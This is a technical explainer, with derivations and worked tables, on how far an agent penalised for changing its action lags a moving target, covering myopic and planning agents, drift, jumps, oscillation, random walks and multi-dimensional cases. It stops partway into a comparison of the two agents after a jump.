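# How far an agent falls behind a moving target when it is penalised for changing its action

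## What is a change penalty, and why does it make an agent follow late?

A change penalty penalises an agent for the difference between its current action and its previous one. The agent may be a motor controller, a thermostat, a firm that hires and lays off workers, or a neural network that steers a robot. It usually has a target, which is the action that would be best right now if there were no change penalty. When the target moves, keeping the same action leaves the agent off target, but changing it incurs the penalty. The agent therefore moves only part of the way, and if the target keeps moving, the agent keeps trailing it.

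A typical change penalty applies to the joints of a walking robot. The controller sends every joint a new command at each time step, and *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts from the reward 0.1 times the squared difference between each joint's command and the previous one. If a joint's command has to change by 0.2, doing it in one step gives a penalty of 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. Doing it in two steps of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.1 × 0.01 twice, or 0.002 in total. The term is meant to discourage abrupt changes, and squaring the difference does this by penalising a sudden change more than the same change spread over several steps.

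### Why designers charge for change

The simplest reason to penalise an agent for changing its action is wear on equipment. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) gives this reason for its penalty, since frequent small adjustments to a building's heating and cooling may gain very little while shortening the life of valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) prices the wear in the same currency as the electricity bill, charging its heat-pump controller €0.0133 each time the compressor starts. The controller can avoid this charge by never running the compressor or by running it without a break. A change penalty therefore differs from a charge for effort, because an agent that works hard but steadily incurs no penalty.

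The same reasoning applies beyond machinery. Goel and Wierman (2019), in *An Online Algorithm for Smoothed Regression and LQR Control*, trace one line of theory back to data centres, where the penalty represented the wear and lost performance from reconfiguring servers. Nutz and Voss (2026), in *The Convergence Rate of Stochastic Tracking with Application to Optimal Execution*, study financial traders who face a quadratic penalty on their trading rate, which keeps them from bursts of buying or selling that would reveal information to the market.

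Another reason to penalise changes is chatter, the rapid back-and-forth switching of an action that achieves little. Agents trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) are especially prone to it. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learned controllers whose rapid, erratic actions stress robot arms and waste energy in buildings. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), reinforcement learning tends to exploit high-frequency signals to collect more reward, and the resulting jitter can make a controller fail when engineers move it from simulation to a real robot. The usual remedy for four-legged and humanoid robots has been to penalise the rate of change of actions, though engineers have to tune the penalty's weight by hand. Oscillating joints could also destabilise a robot meant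 to work on the Moon, according to *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026).

Another reason to use a change penalty is sensor noise. A controller that follows its sensor readings exactly also follows their errors. The penalty damps its response to both the errors and the target's real movement, and whether that is worth the delay depends on how noisy the readings are.

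The penalty varies in form. The heat pump receives a fixed penalty for each start, while the building controller's penalty depends on the absolute size of each adjustment or its logarithm. The squared difference is common in robotics. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Legged Gym, a software package for training walking robots, uses it. The squared difference is also the easiest form to analyse, because it leads to an exact and simple rule of motion.

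### The basic model

Let the action be a single number, $x$. At step $t$ the target is $\theta_t$, and the previous action was $x_{t-1}$. The agent picks the $x$ that minimises

$$\frac{m}{2}(x-\theta_t)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}(x-x_{t-1})^2 .$$

The first term is the tracking loss, which grows with distance from the target. Its curvature $m$ measures how quickly it grows. The second term is the change penalty, with weight $\lambda$. The factors of one half are there only to cancel the twos that appear in the next line.

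To find the minimum, take the derivative with respect to $x$ and set it to zero:

$$m(x-\theta_t)+\lambda(x-x_{t-1})=0 .$$

Both terms of the cost are upward-opening parabolas, so this point is the lowest one and there is no other. Collecting the $x$'s on one side gives

$$x_t=\frac{m\,\theta_t+\lambda\,x_{t-1}}{m+\lambda},$$

a weighted average of the target and the old action. Now divide top and bottom by $m$ and write $r=\lambda/m$ for the penalty ratio. The average becomes $(\theta_t+r\,x_{t-1})/(1+r)$, which rearranges to

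$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\alpha(\theta_t-x_{t-1}),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

At each step, the agent closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between its previous action and the current target. This fraction is called the smoothing weight.

The derivative also shows why the agent always moves toward the target but never reaches it. The penalty parabola is flat at the old action, so a very small movement adds almost no penalty while reducing the tracking loss at a nonzero rate. Near the target, the tracking loss is almost flat and the penalty is rising steeply, so moving any closer would add more penalty than it removes in tracking loss. The agent stops where the two slopes balance, and at that point the remaining distance is exactly $r$ times the distance just moved.

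The agent knows the target $\theta_t$ before it acts, but moves only part of the way there because changing its action is penalised. Goel and Wierman also assume that the agent knows the current cost before it acts in the wider class of problems they study, to separate the difficulty of linking one decision to the next from the difficulty of not knowing that cost.

The model has several names. In *Best of Both Worlds Guarantees for Smoothed Online Quadratic Optimization*, Bhuyan, Mukherjee and Wierman (2023) use "smoothed online quadratic optimization" for a quadratic tracking loss combined with a squared penalty on changes. They list smart grids and adaptive control among its applications. Economists used the update rule much earlier and called it the partial adjustment model. In *Nature of the Problem and Relation to the Literature*, Nadiri and Rosen (1973) write that researchers fitted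 it to investment and employment data for years, justifying it only intuitively by delivery lags and installation costs. Eisner and Strotz then derived it in 1963 from a firm's optimal behaviour when the cost of investing grows with the square of the rate of investment.

However, data that fit the rule need not come from a quadratic penalty. *Adjustment is Much Slower than You Think* (Caballero and Engel, 2003) describes agents that stay still most of the time and occasionally jump all the way to their targets. The average behaviour of a very large population of these agents is indistinguishable from that of a single agent with a quadratic penalty.

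### Five steps of one case

Take $m=1$ and $\lambda=9$. Then $r=9$ and $\alpha=1/10$. Suppose a joint and its target are both at 0 degrees, and the target then jumps to 10 degrees and stays there. At the first step the gap is 10 degrees, so the joint moves by 1 degree. The gap is then 9 degrees, so the next move is 0.9 degrees, and so on. The lag in the table is the gap left after each move.

| Step | Target | Move | Action | Lag | Tracking loss | Change penalty |
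|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 9.000 | 40.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.900 | 1.900 | 8.100 | 32.81 | 3.65 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.810 | 2.710 | 7.290 | 26.57 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.729 | 3.439 | 6.561 | 21.52 | 2.39 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.656 | 4.095 | 5.905 | 17.43 | 1.94 |

After five steps the joint has covered about 41 per cent of the distance. The agent accepts large tracking losses alongside small penalties because it minimises their sum. At step 1, moving 1 degree gives a total of 45, and no other move gives a lower total in that step. Staying at 0 would give 50, all of it tracking loss, and going straight to 10 would give 450, all of it penalty.

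### An average of past targets

The update rule refers only to the current target and the previous action. The previous action, however, already depends on the previous target. Write the rule as $x_t=\alpha\theta_t+(1-\alpha)x_{t-1}$ and replace $x_{t-1}$ by the same expression one step earlier:

$$x_t=\alpha\theta_t+\alpha(1-\alpha)\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)^2x_{t-2}.$$

Repeating the substitution back to the start gives

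$$x_t=\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-\alpha)^k\,\theta_{t-k}+(1-\alpha)^t x_0 .$$

So the action is a weighted average of all the targets so far and the starting point, whose weight shrinks with each step. With $\alpha=0.1$, the current target gets a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081. The seven most recent targets together have just over half the weight. The agent is late because it acts on a mix of the target's current and past positions, with an average age of $r$ steps, which is nine in this case.

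Forecasters call this calculation exponential smoothing, which Robert Goodell Brown proposed in 1956 for predicting demand. They apply it to noisy data to estimate a quantity they cannot observe. The agent does the same arithmetic because it is penalised for changing its action, not because it is trying to estimate something hidden.

Economics has a close parallel in consumers whose spending follows income with a delay. Pollock's *The Geometric Lag Scheme* gives two accounts of this delay. In one, the consumer knows the desired level of spending, but habit slows the adjustment to it. In the other, the consumer adjusts spending freely but revises a belief about normal income only gradually. Both accounts give the same geometrically shrinking weights on past income and differ only in how random disturbances carry over from one period to the next. An observer therefore cannot tell from the delay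 alone whether an agent is slow to learn its target or slow to change its action.

Engineers class exponential smoothing as a low-pass filter, which is anything that lets slow variation through almost unchanged and weakens fast variation. The wall between two flats does this to sound, letting through a neighbour's bass line but little of the cymbals. Averaging over time has the same effect because quick ups and downs cancel within the averaging period, while slow changes last long enough to move the average.

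In the numerical case, if the target flips between +1 and −1 at every step, the action settles into flipping between about +0.05 and −0.05, so roughly 95 per cent of the movement disappears. If the target flips only once every fifty steps, the action lags behind each flip but covers more than 99 per cent of the distance before the next one.

This kind of filter responds to how fast the target changes, regardless of why it changes. On the first step after a jump, a lasting change can't be distinguished from a brief one, so the agent moves a tenth of the way to the target in either case. Moving slowly keeps the agent from overreacting to a brief change, but makes it lag for a long time after a lasting one.

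### One number for smoothness and for speed

In the basic model, a designer cannot make the agent move more gently without also making it close the gap more slowly. The parameters $m$ and $\lambda$ affect the agent's path only through $\alpha$, which determines both how large the moves are and how quickly the gap closes. Multiplying $m$ and $\lambda$ by the same factor does not change the path.

For the same 10-degree jump, with $r=1$, and so $\alpha=0.5$, the joint moves 5 degrees at the first step and has covered 9.7 degrees after five. With $r=9$, it moves 1 degree at the first step and has covered 4.1 after five. With $r=99$, it moves 0.1 degrees at first and has covered about half a degree after five. An agent with no penalty follows the target exactly, including its jitter, and an agent with a very large penalty hardly moves.

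In the basic model, penalising changes in action amounts to filtering the actions, so it also weakens the agent's response. The two are often compared as separate remedies for jitter. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* makes this comparison for robots, and objects to filtering because it significantly weakens the response to disturbances. A learned controller can do better than the basic model because it can anticipate, but replacing the filter with a penalty does not by itself avoid the weaker response.

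The lag therefore cannot be worked out from the penalty weight alone. The walking robot's weight of 0.1 on the squared difference corresponds to $\lambda=0.2$. If the rest of the reward had a curvature of $m=2$ around the best command, an agent following the basic rule would close 91 per cent of the gap at each step, but with $m=0.02$ it would close only 9 per cent. Designers set the penalty weight but rarely know the curvature, which may well change from moment to moment. For example, a foot on a ledge has less room for error than one on flat ground. This is probably partly why tuning these weights takes so much trial and error.

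The agent described so far is myopic, meaning it minimises only the current step's tracking loss plus change penalty. A planning agent minimises the expected sum of these terms over current and future steps, so it also takes into account how much closing the gap now will reduce later losses and penalties. Robots trained by reinforcement learning are closer to planners, because they are trained to maximise long-run reward.

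Nutz and Voss use both kinds of agent in a continuous-time version of the problem, where the penalty is on the speed of movement. They measure how well a planner can do by calculating how well a simpler control does. This control, which they call myopic, always steers towards the target's present position. Its speed is the current gap divided by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the penalty weight and the tracking loss has a curvature of 1. Its path is again an exponentially weighted average of the target's past positions, with weights that decay over a time constant of $\sqrt{\kappa}$.

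## How far behind does the agent fall when the target drifts, jumps or oscillates?

The lag depends on how the target moves as well as on the penalty. With $r=9$, a joint whose target drifts by half a degree per step ends up 4.5 degrees behind. If the target instead moves half a degree up or down at random each step, the joint is typically about 1 degree off. For the myopic agent, one recursion gives both figures and also covers jumps and oscillations.

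Let $e_t=\theta_t-x_t$ be the lag after the agent's move at step $t$, and let $\Delta\theta_t=\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}$ be the target's latest movement. Just before the agent moves, the gap is the previous lag plus that movement. The agent closes a fraction $\alpha$ of it and leaves the rest:

$$e_t=(1-\alpha)(e_{t-1}+\Delta\theta_t).$$

Write $q=1-\alpha=r/(1+r)$ for the fraction left open, which is 0.9 when $r=9$. If the agent starts on target, substituting the recursion into itself gives

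$$e_t=q\,\Delta\theta_t+q^2\,\Delta\theta_{t-1}+q^3\,\Delta\theta_{t-2}+\dots$$

Each movement of the target leaves a remainder that shrinks by the factor $q$ at every step, and the lag is the sum of these remainders. They add up when the target keeps moving in the same direction and largely cancel when it moves back and forth.

### Steady drift

Suppose the target moves by $v$ at every step. The agent starts off too slow, because it moves only a tenth of a small gap, so the gap grows. It stops growing once a tenth of the gap equals $v$. For $v=0.5$ degrees, that happens when the gap is 5 degrees before the move, which leaves 4.5 after it. In general, setting $e_t=e_{t-1}=e$ gives

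$$e=q(e+v)\quad\Rightarrow\quad e=\frac{q}{1-q}\,v=r\,v .$$

This is exact for any $r$. Doubling the penalty doubles the lag, and so does doubling the speed.

The action follows the target's path $r$ steps late, because $x_t=\theta_t-rv$ is where the target was $r$ steps earlier. A controller that acts 50 times a second with $r=9$ is therefore 0.18 seconds late, whatever the target's speed.

The full lag takes time to build up. If the agent starts on target, its lag after $t$ steps is $rv(1-q^t)$, so with $r=9$ it passes half its final value after 7 steps and reaches 90 per cent after 22. Jensen (2004), in *Forecasting Theory*, illustrates the lag of exponential smoothing with a series that rises by 1 per step between steps 20 and 30, smoothed with $\alpha$ at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The full lags would be 1.5, 4 and 9, but the rise lasts only ten steps, and by the formula the smoothed series are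 1.49, 3.57 and 5.86 behind when it ends. A heavily penalised agent may never reach its full lag if the target keeps changing direction.

The same expression appears in neural network training. Many training methods use momentum, which means they follow a running average of recent gradients (the signals for how to change the network's parameters) instead of the latest one. In *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) study Muon, a momentum-based method for training large language models. They derive that a running average which keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its old value at each step trails a steadily drifting signal by $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the drift per step. Their $\beta$ corresponds to $q$ here, so the lag is again $rv$.

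They also ran a simulation with $\beta=0.95$ ($r=19$) and raised the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.2, which makes the gradients change faster. The error in what the model learned stayed small at low learning rates and grew once the gradients changed noticeably within the memory of the average.

**What the lag costs.** In steady drift the tracking loss per step is

$$\frac{m}{2}e^2=\frac{m}{2}\,r^2v^2,$$

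so doubling either the penalty or the speed quadruples it. With $m=1$, $r=9$ and $v=0.5$ it is 10.125.

This lag does not reduce the agent's change penalty. The agent moves by $v$ at each step, just as an agent sitting exactly on the target would, so both incur the same penalty of $(\lambda/2)v^2=1.125$, and the lagging agent incurs the tracking loss as well. To catch up, it would have to make one move of 5 degrees, with a penalty of 112.5. The tracking loss it then avoided would make up for the extra penalty in 11 steps ($r+2$ steps in general). The myopic agent never makes this move because it minimises only the current step's loss. The control that Nutz and Voss use to bound a planning agent's total loss moves faster, and its lag under drift, $\sqrt{\kappa}\,v$, grows only with the square root of the penalty weight.

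**Seeing the target late.** So far the agent has known the current target before acting. If it knows only the previous one, it trails that one by $rv$, and the target has since moved another $v$. The lag becomes $(1+r)v$, or 5 degrees in the example. Removing the penalty would still leave a lag of $v$. If the information is $d$ steps old, the lag is $(r+d)v$, so a one-step delay doubles the lag when $r$ is 1 but adds only 2% when $r$ is 50.

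Dall'Anese, Simonetto and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Learning with Information Streams*, use this difference in timing to distinguish time-varying optimisation from online learning. In time-varying optimisation, the algorithm has access to the current cost function but lacks the time to minimise it fully before the next one arrives. In online learning, it has to choose an action with access only to the previous cost function.

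**Irregular paths.** If a target never moves more than $v$ per step, the lag is largest when it drifts steadily at $v$ in one direction. The recursion implies $|e_t|\le q(|e_{t-1}|+v)$, so the lag on any such path cannot exceed $rv$ once the effect of the starting position has faded. This is a special case of a bound that Dall'Anese and colleagues give for algorithms in which each step reduces the distance from the optimum to at most $q$ times its previous value. If the optimum moves by at most $\sigma$ per step and the algorithm's gradients are exact, the distance eventually stays below $q\sigma/(1-q)$, which equals $r\sigma$ when $q=r/(1+r)$.

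Their algorithms lag because computation is slow, and nothing penalises them for moving, but the arithmetic is the same. One gradient step of size $a$ on the tracking loss closes a fraction $am$ of the gap, which is exponential smoothing with $\alpha=am$. Taking more steps per unit of time reduces the lag because the target moves less between steps. In their video example, an algorithm separating traffic from the background in a stream of clips did better with ten steps per clip than with two.

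### A single jump

When the target jumps by $J$ and then stays put, there is only one remainder. After $k$ moves the gap is

$$e_k=J\left(\frac{r}{1+r}\right)^{k}.$$

Setting this to $J/2$ gives the half-life,

$$k_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+1/r)},$$

which is 6.6 steps for $r=9$ and about $0.7r$ steps when $r$ is large. With a quadratic penalty, the half-life does not depend on the size of the jump. The time to come within a fixed distance of the target does, but only weakly. To come within 0.1 degrees, the agent needs 44 steps after a jump of 10 degrees and 51 after a jump of 20, because doubling the jump adds one half-life.

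In *The First-Order IIR Filter*, Robertson (2025) added noise to a rectangular pulse, which is a jump up followed 4,096 steps later by a jump down, and smoothed it once with $\alpha=1/8$ and once with $\alpha=1/32$. In the notation used here, these are $r=7$ and $r=31$, with half-lives of 5.2 and 21.8 steps. The lighter smoothing left the pulse almost undistorted, while the heavier smoothing visibly distorted its edges. Both half-lives are much shorter than the pulse. If the pulse had lasted only 20 steps, the heavier filter would have risen less than halfway before the pulse ended.

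Adding up the lag over all the steps after the jump gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}Jq^k=\frac{q}{1-q}J=rJ,$$

or 90 degree-steps for a 10-degree jump. The factor is the same $r$ as for drift because a drifting target is one that makes a small jump of $v$ at every step. At any moment the agent still has the remainders of all the earlier jumps to close, and they add up to $rv$.

The tracking loss adds up differently, because squaring gives more weight to the large gaps just after the jump. Its total is

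$$\frac{m}{2}J^2\,\frac{q^2}{1-q^2}=\frac{m}{2}J^2\,\frac{r^2}{1+2r},$$

which is about 213 for $m=1$, $r=9$ and $J=10$, nearly half of it from the first three steps. For large $r$ the fraction is close to $r/2$, so doubling the penalty roughly doubles the total loss from a jump, whereas it quadruples the loss from drift. A penalty weight that engineers tuned on sudden changes can therefore turn out much too heavy for a target that moves steadily.

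### Oscillation

Now let the target swing between $+A$ and $-A$ as $\theta_t=A\cos(\omega t)$. The frequency $\omega$ is in radians per step, so a full cycle takes $2\pi/\omega$ steps. After a while the action swings at the same frequency, but less widely and later. To find how much less and how much later, write the target as the complex number $Ae^{i\omega t}$ and the action as $F\,Ae^{i\omega t}$. The update rule then becomes $F=\alpha+(1-\alpha)e^{-i\omega}F$, and solving for $F$ gives

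$$F(\omega)=\frac{\alpha}{1-(1-\alpha)e^{-i\omega}}=\frac{1}{1+r(1-e^{-i\omega})}.$$

Robertson derives the first of these forms. The magnitude of $F$ is the gain, meaning the action's amplitude as a fraction of the target's. Its angle gives the phase lag $\varphi$, which is how far through the cycle the action trails:

$$|F|=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2r(1+r)(1-\cos\omega)}},\qquad \tan\varphi=\frac{r\sin\omega}{1+r(1-\cos\omega)}.$$

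When the swing is slow, $\cos\omega$ is nearly 1 and $\sin\omega$ is nearly $\omega$, so the gain is close to 1 and the phase lag is close to $r\omega$. Dividing the phase lag by $\omega$ gives a delay of about $r$ steps, the same as for drift, because a slow swing is nearly a steady drift over any short stretch.

At higher frequencies the delay changes. For $r=9$ the formulas give:

| Cycle length (steps) | Gain | Delay (steps) | Amplitude of the lag, as a share of $A$ |
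|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.995 | 9.0 | 0.09 |
| 60 | 0.71 | 7.0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

The delay shrinks as the target oscillates faster, but the agent does not track it any better. With a two-step cycle, the delay is zero only because the action flips at the same moments as the target. The last column is a better guide to performance, and it rises towards 1, the value for an agent that never moves. Because each frequency has its own delay, shifting the action's path earlier by a fixed number of steps would not line it up with a target that mixes several frequencies.

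Engineers usually place a filter's cut-off, the boundary between the frequencies it passes and those it blocks, where the gain is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. For small $\alpha$, Robertson approximates the cut-off frequency as $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ radians per step, which equals $1/r$. That corresponds to a cycle of $2\pi r$ steps, so an agent follows most of an oscillation whose cycle is longer than about $6r$ steps. For $r=9$, the approximation gives a cycle of 57 steps.

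The exact cut-off satisfies $\cos\omega=1-1/(2r(1+r))$, which gives a period of 60 steps for $r=9$. As the engineering blog mbedded.ninja points out, this equation has no solution when $\alpha$ is above about 0.828, or $r$ below about 0.21. The agent then reproduces more than 71 per cent of the target's amplitude even when the target flips at every step.

### A random walk

A random-walk target takes independent steps with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The agent's average lag is then zero, since the target is as likely to move up as down, so the useful measure is the variance of the lag. Call it $V$. The new step is independent of the old lag, so the two variances add before the agent closes part of the gap:

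$$V=q^2(V+s^2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\frac{q^2}{1-q^2}s^2=\frac{r^2}{1+2r}\,s^2 .$$

The typical lag is the square root of this, $s\,r/\sqrt{1+2r}$. For $r=9$ and $s=0.5$ it is 1.03 degrees, less than a quarter of the 4.5 degrees under a drift with steps of the same size. The lag is smaller because the agent still has about $r$ steps' worth of old movements to catch up with, but many of them have cancelled each other. For large $r$ the typical lag is close to $s\sqrt{r/2}$, so quadrupling the penalty roughly doubles it.

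Here the agent does benefit from lagging. Its mean squared movement is $s^2/(1+2r)$, which for $r=9$ is a nineteenth of the target's. With $m=1$ and $s=0.5$, the tracking loss and penalty together average 0.59 per step, about half the penalty of 1.125 that an agent would incur by following the target exactly. Under steady drift, the same rule with the same weights averaged 11.25, ten times the 1.125 for exact following.

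Real targets often do both, drifting by $v$ on average with random steps around that average. Because the recursion is linear, the two lags add, and the mean squared lag is

$$r^2v^2+\frac{r^2}{1+2r}s^2 .$$

The drift contributes more than the randomness to the mean squared lag when $v$ exceeds $s/\sqrt{1+2r}$, which is only $0.23s$ for $r=9$. A drift of this size would be hard to see in a plot of the target over a few steps, but it would account for half of the mean squared lag. The threshold falls as the penalty increases.

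### The scalings side by side

The last two columns of the table apply when $r$ is large and the penalty weight doubles while the curvature stays the same.

| Target's motion | Lag | With $r=9$ | Effect on lag | Effect on tracking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of $v$ per step | $rv$ | 4.5 for $v=0.5$ | doubles | quadruples |
| Drift seen one step late | $(1+r)v$ | 5.0 for $v=0.5$ | nearly doubles | nearly quadruples |
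| Jump of $J$ | $J(r/(1+r))^k$ after $k$ steps, $rJ$ in total | half-life 6.6 steps, total 90 for $J=10$ | half-life and total double | total doubles |
| Slow oscillation | amplitude about $r\omega A$ | 0.94 for $A=10$ and a 600-step cycle | doubles | quadruples |
| Fast oscillation | amplitude just under $A$ | 9.5 for $A=10$ and a 2-step cycle | hardly changes | hardly changes |
| Random walk with step variance $s^2$ | typically $s\,r/\sqrt{1+2r}$ | 1.03 for $s=0.5$ | grows by about 40 per cent | doubles |

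### Many dimensions

Most controllers set several numbers at once, such as the commands for all of a robot's joints. The action and the target are then vectors, and a curvature matrix $H$ takes the place of $m$. The agent minimises

$$\tfrac12(x-\theta_t)^{\top}H(x-\theta_t)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x-x_{t-1}\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $H(\theta_t-x_t)=\lambda(x_t-x_{t-1})$, or in words, curvature times lag equals penalty weight times movement. In steady drift the action eventually moves by $v$ at every step, where $v$ is now a vector. Therefore $He=\lambda v$, and

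$$e=\lambda H^{-1}v .$$

In one dimension this is again $\lambda v/m=rv$. In several dimensions, each principal direction of $H$ has its own penalty ratio, $\lambda$ divided by the curvature in that direction. The agent trails most in the direction where the objective is flattest, because an error there produces only a weak pull back towards the target.

Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the penalty weight is $\lambda=9$, and the target drifts by 0.5 per step in each direction. The penalty ratios are then 9 and 900, so the lags settle at 4.5 and 450. At the same distance from the target, the tracking loss in the flat direction is a hundredth of that in the steep one, so a lag of 4.5 gives a loss of 0.1 in the flat direction and 10.1 in the steep one.

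How much the lag in a flat direction matters depends on how long the drift lasts. After 100 steps the agent trails by 47 in the flat direction, ten times as far as in the steep one, but the two tracking losses are about equal at 11.2 and 10.1, so the larger lag would not matter much if the drift stopped there. If the drift continues for several thousand steps, the lag reaches 450 and the loss reaches about 1,012 per step, a hundred times the loss in the steep direction. For a given $\lambda$ and speed, the eventual loss is $\lambda^2v^2/(2m)$, which is larger in flatter directions.

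After a jump, the total tracking loss hardly depends on the curvature. A 10-degree jump produces a summed loss of 213 in the steep direction and 225 in the flat one. The flat direction has a small loss at each step, but its half-life is 624 steps.

The lag also need not point along the target's path. Consider a robot arm with two joints whose angles add up to the direction in which the hand points. The task depends strongly on the sum of the angles and only weakly on their difference, so let the curvature be 1 along the first combination and 0.01 along the second. This corresponds to a tracking loss of $\tfrac14(e_1+e_2)^2+0.0025(e_1-e_2)^2$. Keep $\lambda=9$, and let the target for joint 1 drift by 0.01 degrees per step while the target for joint 2 stays still. The formula gives

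$$e=\lambda H^{-1}v=(4.545,\,-4.455).$$

Joint 1 ends up about 4.5 degrees behind its target, and joint 2 ends up about 4.5 degrees past its target, which never changed. The two errors almost cancel, so the hand points only 0.09 degrees off. An engineer who looked only at the joint angles would think the controller was failing, even though the error is hardly noticeable at the hand.

In a penalised agent, curvature alone determines how long the agent's memory is in each direction, which is not always the right basis. For signals observed through noise, Chen and colleagues prove that the best memory length depends on how fast the signal drifts relative to the noise. The two criteria may agree in some cases. Chen and colleagues also compared standard Muon with a variant that adds a slower running average in the flat directions, training a language model of 0.12 billion parameters with each.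 The variant finished with a validation loss of 2.9888, against 3.0097 for standard Muon. Each was run only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

When the loss has no curvature, distance from the target may not show how much the agent loses by lagging. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the loss is a straight line over an interval of length $D$, and its slope rises by a small amount $h$ at each step. The best action is at the upper end of the interval while the slope is negative and moves to the lower end once it turns positive, so the target jumps by $D$ in one step, however slowly the slope changes. An agent with no change penalty that exactly minimises the previous step's loss is then off by $D$, but its excess loss on that step is at most $Dh$, which is close to zero if $h$ is small.

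Dall'Anese and colleagues recommend measuring distance when the loss curves upwards strongly enough to have a single best point, and the summed excess loss when it does not. The two-joint arm has a single best point, but the distance in degrees is still a poor measure of how well the hand is aimed.

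## How much of the lag remains if the agent plans ahead?

With $r=9$, a myopic agent trails a steadily drifting target by nine steps' worth of movement, although within 11 steps the reduction in error from catching up would offset the extra penalty. A planning agent takes that later reduction into account, and its remaining lag depends on what it expects the target to do. If it foresees the drift and weights future losses the same as present ones, it ends up with no lag. If every movement of the target comes as a surprise, it trails by about 2.5 steps' worth of movement, and this lag grows with the square root of the penalty.

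### The planning agent's rule

The planning agent minimises the expected sum of present and future costs,

$$E_t\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta^k\left[\frac m2(x_{t+k}-\theta_{t+k})^2+\frac\lambda2(x_{t+k}-x_{t+k-1})^2\right].$$

The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a cost one step later relative to the same cost now. $E_t$ is the expectation given what the agent knows at step $t$, which includes the current target. With $\beta=0$ the agent is myopic.

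The action $x_t$ appears in the current tracking loss, in the current penalty, and in the next step's penalty, because the next change starts from $x_t$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$m(x_t-\theta_t)+\lambda(x_t-x_{t-1})-\beta\lambda(E_tx_{t+1}-x_t)=0.$$

The last term is new. If the agent expects to keep moving in the same direction, moving a little further now saves some of the next penalty. Dividing by $m$ and rearranging,

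$$(1+r+\beta r)\,x_t=\theta_t+r\,x_{t-1}+\beta r\,E_tx_{t+1}.$$

This still contains the unknown next action. To remove it, let $w_t=x_t-\delta x_{t-1}$, where $\delta$ solves

$$\beta r z^2-(1+r+\beta r)z+r=0.$$

The left side equals $r$ at $z=0$ and $-1$ at $z=1$, so there is a root between 0 and 1. The product of the two roots is $1/\beta$, so the other one is above 1 and would send the action off to infinity. Taking $\delta$ as the smaller root turns the condition into

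$$w_t=\frac{\delta}{r}\theta_t+\beta\delta\,E_tw_{t+1}.$$

Substituting this equation into itself replaces each future $w$ with a future target. The weights on the targets add up to $1-\delta$, and the rule becomes

$$x_t=\delta x_{t-1}+(1-\delta)A_t,\qquad A_t=(1-\beta\delta)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\beta\delta)^kE_t\theta_{t+k}.$$

The agent still closes a fixed fraction of a gap at each step, but the gap is now the distance to $A_t$, a weighted average of the current target and the expected future ones. Call $A_t$ the aim. With $\beta=1$,

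$$\delta=\frac{1+2r-\sqrt{1+4r}}{2r},$$

which is 0.718 for $r=9$, so the planner closes 28 per cent of the gap to its aim at each step, against the myopic agent's 10 per cent of the gap to the target. Only the expected future targets enter the rule. Because the costs are quadratic, uncertainty about the target raises the expected cost without changing the action.

Economists derived rules of this kind in the 1950s. *A Linear Programming Approach to Production and Employment Scheduling* describes a factory that knows the monthly demand for its product and has to choose production rates and a workforce that minimise the cost of wages, overtime, hiring, layoffs, inventory and shortages. The cost of hiring and layoffs is a change penalty on the size of the workforce. Holt, Modigliani and Simon worked with a manufacturing firm to develop a linear rule for these decisions, which they presented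 in *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling* (1955). In *Derivation of a Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment* (1956), Holt, Modigliani and Muth derived the rule from quadratic costs and reported that it would have done significantly better than the company's actual decisions.

That comparison is weak evidence for the value of planning. *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* found no report of any company using the rule more than twenty years later. It also re-examined the original cost comparisons, which came from a paint company, and argued that coordinating workforce, production and inventory may bring little benefit beyond that of better inventory management.

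The one-variable version is closer to the model here. Econometricians call it the linear quadratic adjustment cost model, the name that Engsted and Haldrup (1995), in *Estimating the LQAC Model with I(2) Variables*, use. Tinsley (1998), in *Rational Error Correction*, describes its solution as partial adjustment towards a discounted average of expected future targets, and traces it to his own work of 1970. He also rewrites it in a form that separates catching up from anticipating:

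$$x_t-x_{t-1}=(1-\delta)(\theta_{t-1}-x_{t-1})+(1-\delta)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\beta\delta)^kE_t\Delta\theta_{t+k}.$$

The first term on the right corrects the lag left from the previous step. The sum responds to the target's latest movement and to the movements the agent expects. According to Tinsley, *Error Correction, Partial Adjustment and All That* (Nickell, 1985) was apparently the first paper to explore the link between such planning rules and the "error correction" equations that statisticians were already fitting to economic data.

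Real firms and households may not follow the rule. Tinsley lists many studies in which researchers tested it against data and rejected it when they assumed that people forecast as well as their information allows. He attributes this partly to the assumption that people are averse only to changes in the level of what they choose.

### Why the myopic agent is too slow by its own standards

Suppose the target again jumps 10 degrees, with $m=1$, $\lambda=9$ and $\beta=1$. Neither agent anticipates the jump, and the planner expects the target to stay where it now is, so its aim is the target itself.

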